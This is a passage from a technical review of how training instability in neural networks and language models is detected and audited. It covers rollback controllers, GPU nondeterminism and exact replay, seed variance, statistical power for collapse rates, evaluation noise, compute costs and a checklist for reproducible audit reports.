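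The monitor still needs a control run, because a low stable rank can be normal. An engineer training a very large model usually doesn't have one, though an auditor does. Huang and colleagues also tested the attention monitor on the kind of fault they had designed it to find. They give no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate in their main text. Under the mildest fault, their recommended measure was 9.9 per cent lower than in the control run at step 35,000, but they mark no upturn in the loss. Without a threshold and a longer run, it isn't clear whether an alarm at that step would be false.

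The paper's first version, *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026), appeared in June and claimed to give warnings "thousands of steps before loss divergence". The October version's abstract is more cautious, claiming only that the signals appear before the damage is visible in overall training measurements.

### Stopping an update without forecasting it

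Or's rollback controller from January 2026 avoids the need for a long-range forecast. Like the update-size detector that Altenbernd and colleagues tested, it judges each update as it happens. It rejects an update if the following difference exceeds a fixed limit:

v = loss on the held-out examples after the proposed update − moving average of earlier accepted losses

In Or's experiments, v rose sharply when the amplified gradients began, and the controller reduced the damage and sped up recovery in both networks.

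Or proves that the held-out loss of any accepted state can't exceed the moving average by more than the limit. The bound protects against sudden jumps but not against slow deterioration. Suppose the limit is 0.5, each accepted loss has a weight of 0.1 in the moving average, and the loss rises by 0.04 at every step. The gap between the loss and the average settles at 0.04 / 0.1, or 0.4, which is below the limit, so the controller accepts every update even though the loss rises by 4 over 100 steps.

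The controller's false-alarm rate is uncertain. Although Or reports no false positives in normal training, the paper also says that rollbacks "rarely" occurred outside the injected disturbance, which suggests that there were some. Even if there were none, the 20 runs had only about 240 undisturbed steps each, or 4,800 in total. If the steps were independent, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600 steps, or 31 in a 50,000-step run.

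Or's experiments tested the controller only on amplified gradients, a disturbance severe enough to make the held-out loss jump at once. They therefore can't show whether the controller would catch a milder fault, or one like BLOOM's clipping bug that leaves the loss looking normal.

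## Can an audit be reproduced?

Reproducing an audit can mean three different things:

- Exact replay: the same code, seeds and hardware produce the same run, bit for bit.
- Repetition over seeds: the same code produces a similar result when the seeds change.
- Independent replication: another team writes its own code and reaches the same conclusion.

An audit can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, a PPO run may collapse after a learning-rate spike every time an engineer replays it, even though most runs with other seeds do not. The replay would confirm what happened in that run, but it would not show that the collapse is typical of PPO.

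### What exact replay needs

To replay a run, an engineer has to restore the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state of every random number generator. She also needs the GPUs to add numbers in the same order each time, because a computer rounds after every addition. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in 32-bit arithmetic:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0
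(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

In the first line, the small number disappears when the computer rounds the sum in brackets.

GPUs normally don't add numbers in a fixed order. In the backward pass of attention, many processors each compute part of a gradient and add it to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order in which they finish varies, so the rounding does too. Software can fix the order, but Qiang and colleagues report that this lowers the speed of the pass by up to 37.9 per cent. With that largest slowdown, a training run that normally spends a fifth of its time on the pass would take about 12 per cent longer. They recovered part of the lost speed by rearranging the work, which made the deterministic pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Making the other operations in a language model deterministic usually slows training only a little.

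PyTorch, which many researchers use to train networks, has a deterministic mode, but according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), it guarantees identical results only within one PyTorch release on one platform. Two laboratories that use the same code and seeds on different GPUs may therefore get different runs.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, set out to remove this limit. They work at Gensyn, a company that trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any training step on different hardware and get exactly the same numbers. They had to deal with several differences between machines:

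- Some chips compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again.
- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default.
- Each platform's random number generator draws different numbers from the same seed.
- Ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the batches when the number of GPUs changes.

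Their software makes every machine follow the same rule for each of these. This made training on 48 GPUs about five times slower than with ordinary PyTorch, and few auditors would accept that slowdown. Most don't need the software, because the same team usually trains the disturbed run and its control on the same machine.

A published run of this kind could still serve as the control, so an auditor would have to train only the perturbed copy. Donaghy and colleagues released a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The auditor could load one, confirm that her computer reproduces the next published steps, then return to the checkpoint, inject a perturbation and continue training. This would still be slow on one GPU, because each step covers 4.7 million tokens. Judging by the speed of the team's eight-GPU machine, one H100 would take about 15 minutes per step, or about five days for 500 steps.

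### How a rounding difference becomes a different network

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the differences between runs. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. For each source, they made 100 runs, varying only that source.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of final accuracy, in percentage points |
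|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Order of the images | 0.25 |
| Random alterations of the images | 0.23 |
| Rounding on the GPU | 0.22 |
| All of these | 0.26 |

Rounding alone caused almost as much spread as all the sources together. To find out why, Summers and Dinneen changed one initial weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows. Two runs that differed only in this way were 0.18 points apart in accuracy after one epoch, 10.4 points apart after three, and 0.12 points apart at the end. Over many runs, these one-bit changes produced about as much spread as any other source. Once two runs differ at all, the instability of training seems to determine how far apart they end up.

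Fixing the seeds is therefore not enough to make a matched control. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that their undisturbed copies were identical at the end of training, and Altenbernd and colleagues report that the weights matched exactly when they injected no fault. Zhang and colleagues describe "strict seeding and checkpointing" but do not mention deterministic GPU operations, and they ran their RL experiments on two GPU models. If a disturbed run and its control used different GPU models, rounding alone would have made them diverge. This probably matters little when a run collapses within a few steps of a learning-rate spike, but it matters more for small differences that appear thousands of steps later.

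Rounding differences need not change a study's conclusion. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on optimizers for language models, repeated eight runs with the same nominal seeds. The results moved by up to 0.0029, too little to change the comparison with other optimizers. The paper rightly presents this as a check of repeatability, since repeating the same seeds doesn't show what would happen with new ones.

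### How far do healthy runs drift apart?

A deterministic control shows that the perturbation caused the difference between the two runs, but not that it did any harm, because a one-bit change could also have made them differ. The auditor therefore also needs pairs of unperturbed runs that differ only by seed, measured in the same way as the perturbed pairs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses such reruns as the control condition of a fine-tuning study. In that study, scores varied about twice as much between runs as the usual error bar implied, because the error bar covered only the choice of test questions.

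*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the final loss over five runs for language models with 300 million weights. It was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. This pattern is similar to the one in the image classifier.

Suppose that even a harmless perturbation sends a run down a new path, so that its final loss is as good as a fresh draw. The difference between the disturbed run and its control then has a standard deviation of

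√2 × 0.0082 ≈ 0.012

A disturbed run that finishes 0.01 above its control is therefore unremarkable. An auditor would need about a dozen pairs of runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average rise of 0.01.

Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the final losses follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.0082 is compatible with a true value from 0.005 to 0.024. At the upper end, the auditor would need around a hundred pairs.

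She can't use the spread from another paper, because it depends on the training setup. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares language models with 80 million weights over five seeds. For the standard architecture, the loss on a collection of books had a standard deviation of 0.00 when the models saw their training data once, but 0.06 when they saw it 32 times.

The spread also changes during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much predictions differed between models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Smaller models never completed that last phase. An auditor should therefore compare the gap between a disturbed run and its control with the gap between healthy runs at the same step.

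Pairs of runs with different seeds aren't a perfect baseline for a perturbation halfway through training, because they differ from the first step, while a disturbed run and its control are identical up to the injection. Summers and Dinneen tested the effect of this timing by letting runs differ only from a chosen epoch onwards. The spread in accuracy was nearly as large when the differences began after 50 epochs as when they began at the start, and it shrank gradually as they began later.

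This is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks soon settle into one valley. Two networks in the same valley can still differ slightly in accuracy, and Summers and Dinneen's runs received different noise until the end of training.

A closer baseline is a sham perturbation. The auditor makes a third copy at the step where she injects the real perturbation, and changes one weight in it by the smallest possible amount. If the sham copy ends up as far from the control as the disturbed copy does, the distance is no evidence that the real perturbation had a special effect. A good audit uses both sham copies, which measure drift from the moment of injection, and new seeds, which show whether the result holds beyond a single run.

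A sham would also help to interpret the smallest effects in Altenbernd and colleagues' work. They tested bit positions and matrix-multiplication routines only on their best-performing seed. The best of ten seeds is typically about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, which is about 0.009 in loss if the ±0.006 they report is a standard deviation. A harmless fault that changed the course of this run could move its loss back toward the average and so appear slightly harmful. Their most damaging faults had effects many times larger than 0.009.

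### How many seeds are enough?

Audits often report whether a run collapsed, and a yes-or-no result from a few seeds contains little information. If the true collapse rate is p, the chance that five seeds out of five collapse is p⁵. At a rate of 48 per cent this is

0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025

If an algorithm collapses in all five runs, the 95 per cent interval for its collapse rate still extends down to about one half. The interval excludes only rates at which a result this extreme would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time.

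| Collapses | 95 per cent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48 to 100 per cent |
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 52 per cent |
| 0 of 20 | 0 to 17 per cent |

Even 20 runs without a collapse don't rule out a collapse rate of one in six, which would be a serious risk for an expensive model.

Comparing two algorithms is harder still. Suppose that PPO collapses with three seeds out of five and SAC with one out of five. Fisher's exact test takes the total of four collapses in ten runs as given and asks how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten runs collapse. In 110 of them, one algorithm has at least three of the four, so

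p = 110 / 210 ≈ 0.52

If the algorithms did not differ, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so this result is no evidence of a difference. With five seeds each, the auditor would need a split of at least 4 to 0 or 5 to 1 to bring p below the usual limit of 0.05. If the true rates were 60 and 20 per cent, she would need nearly 30 seeds per algorithm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

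Controls make small samples more useful. Moalla and colleagues found that PPO sometimes collapses without any perturbation, so five collapses after a spike might have happened anyway. If five undisturbed runs with the same settings all survive, comparing 5 of 5 collapses with 0 of 5 gives a p-value of 0.008.

The auditor should count independent training runs, not injections. If she disturbs one checkpoint 100 times with different random noise, she learns precisely how that checkpoint responds, but she has tested only one run of the algorithm.

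Language-model researchers rarely have 30 seeds because each run costs so much. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses three to test whether language models benefit from training on artificial sequences before real text. The ordinary models' average score varied by 0.5 points between seeds, while the benefit of the artificial data stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points. This is encouraging for audits, which also compare matched runs. On the BLiMP grammar test, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain.

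The choice of measure affects how many seeds an audit needs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens with each of eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when every run used the same data in the same order, but perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, were relatively stable. An auditor with few seeds could use these two measures, although *Physics of Language Models* warns that perplexity alone is an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

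### Noise in the scores

The same network can also get different scores when an auditor tests it twice. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, separate this evaluation noise from real movement of the weights between checkpoints. Suppose a model answers 500 questions once each and has a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its score then has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

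Averaging 16 answers to every question would reduce this to about 0.6 points.

Wang and colleagues used two remedies, averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints and counting a question as solved if at least one of several attempts was correct. Combining the two raised the rank correlation between scores and training time from 0.38 to 0.63 on HumanEval, a programming test.

Averaging the weights is a poor choice for an audit, because a mixture of checkpoints from before and after the injection could hide a short collapse or show damage that neither network had. Sampling more answers doesn't have this drawback. But counting only the best of several attempts can hide a loss of reliability, since a model can become much less reliable and still succeed once in 16 tries.

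Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling but not differences in rounding. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), one model's outputs can still diverge across types of GPU, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes. Disturbed runs and controls therefore need to be tested on the same hardware with the same batch size. In RL, language models train on answers they generate, so rounding differences in the generating system can also give two matched runs different training data.

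### What three studies release

The best-documented audits and StabilityBench differ a good deal in what they offer to someone who wants to repeat them.

| | Kwok and colleagues | Altenbernd and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Link in the paper | Link in the paper | In a "project repository", with no address |
| Undisturbed copies identical? | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
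| Seeds per condition | Three for training from scratch, two for fine-tuning | Ten for the dose tests, three to 12 for the tests of model size, one for the bit tests | Not stated |
| Training data | Public datasets such as CIFAR-10 | English part of the public C4 dataset | Text not named |
| GPUs | RTX 8000 and L40S | One L40S | V100 and A100 for RL, type not given for language models |

Zhang and colleagues describe StabilityBench as open source. They write that the complete code, configuration files and logs are available "to ensure exact reproducibility", but the preprint gives no address for them. This is a bigger problem than it would be for the other two studies, because readers could use the code to resolve questions left open in the text, such as how long most perturbations last and what counts as a step in RL.

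The logs matter just as much. The preprint's table of run-level metrics doesn't report the spread between runs, and two of its three measures have no formula. The underlying data may still be good. Split evenly across three model sizes and eight perturbations, the 900 perturbed language-model runs would give about 37 per combination. With 37 runs and no collapses, the upper limit on the collapse rate would be about 9 per cent. The actual number per combination is probably lower, since some runs must have been used for the timing tests. Even so, a table of collapses by perturbation, model and seed would be far more informative than the averages.

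### What does an audit cost?

The StabilityBench experiments took 25,200 GPU-hours: about 3 for each of the 3,200 RL runs, 12 for each of the 1,200 language-model runs, and 1,200 for training the meta-state monitor.

The average of 12 hours is lower than one might expect. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For the largest model, with 774 million weights, a run of 150,000 steps would need

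6 × 774 million × 4.9 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

An A100 would need about 20 hours for this even at its theoretical peak speed, which real training never reaches. The average could still be right if most runs used smaller models, fewer steps or faster GPUs, or if the disturbed runs started from saved checkpoints. Without a breakdown, another team can't tell how much GPU time a repeat would need.

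Starting from checkpoints saves a useful amount. Suppose an auditor wants 20 seeds of one language model, the eight standard perturbations that apply to it, a control and a sham, and she injects everything 30 per cent of the way through training. She trains each seed once to that point and then makes ten continuations:

20 × (0.3 + 10 × 0.7) = 146 full runs

Training every copy from the beginning would take 200 runs. At 12 GPU-hours per run, the audit would take about 1,750 GPU-hours, or an eighth of the compute used for StabilityBench's language-model experiments. It covers one model size, one dose and one injection time, but it would give a usable interval for each perturbation.

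If an auditor can't run every perturbation with enough seeds, it is better to drop perturbations than seeds. Eight perturbations with two seeds each would produce a long table of results that might all change if the audit were repeated.

### When another team repeats the experiment

Exact replay can't catch a mistake in the original code, because it repeats the mistake. Another team that writes its own version can find such mistakes and also test whether the result depends on details that the first team didn't think important.

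The early instability of image classifiers has passed this kind of test. Frankle and colleagues found it with continuous training noise, and Kwok and colleagues found it with a single pulse, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of one experimental setup.

In other cases, a second team has reproduced the observation but interpreted it differently. Pawlak did this for the damage from blurred images, and Wu and colleagues did it for Qwen's gains from random rewards. Rerunning the original code with new seeds would not have led to either correction.

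A failure to replicate is harder to interpret. Altenbernd and colleagues' detector worked less well when Xia and colleagues tested it, but Xia's team injected faults far more often, so the two results are compatible. We can compare them only because both teams reported where, how often and how strongly they injected faults. If a second team spiked PPO's learning rate and saw no collapse, it could not tell from Zhang and colleagues' preprint whether the original result was wrong or the spike was different.

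### What an audit report should state

A report that another team can repeat needs at least the following:

- The perturbation's formula, its size relative to what it disturbs, its first and last step, and whether a step means an action or an update.
- The state of the run at the injection, including the learning rate, the optimizer state and the position in the data.
- The seed for each source of randomness, the dataset, the software versions, the type and number of GPUs, and whether two undisturbed copies finish identical.
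- The results of matched controls, and the drift between healthy runs from new seeds or a sham perturbation.
- The number of independent seeds for each condition and the outcome for every seed, including runs that crashed.
- A formula for every metric, with its thresholds and the number of steps allowed for recovery.
- The test set, the test hardware and batch size, and the number of answers per question.
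- A working address for the code, checkpoints and logs, and the GPU-hours for each type of run.
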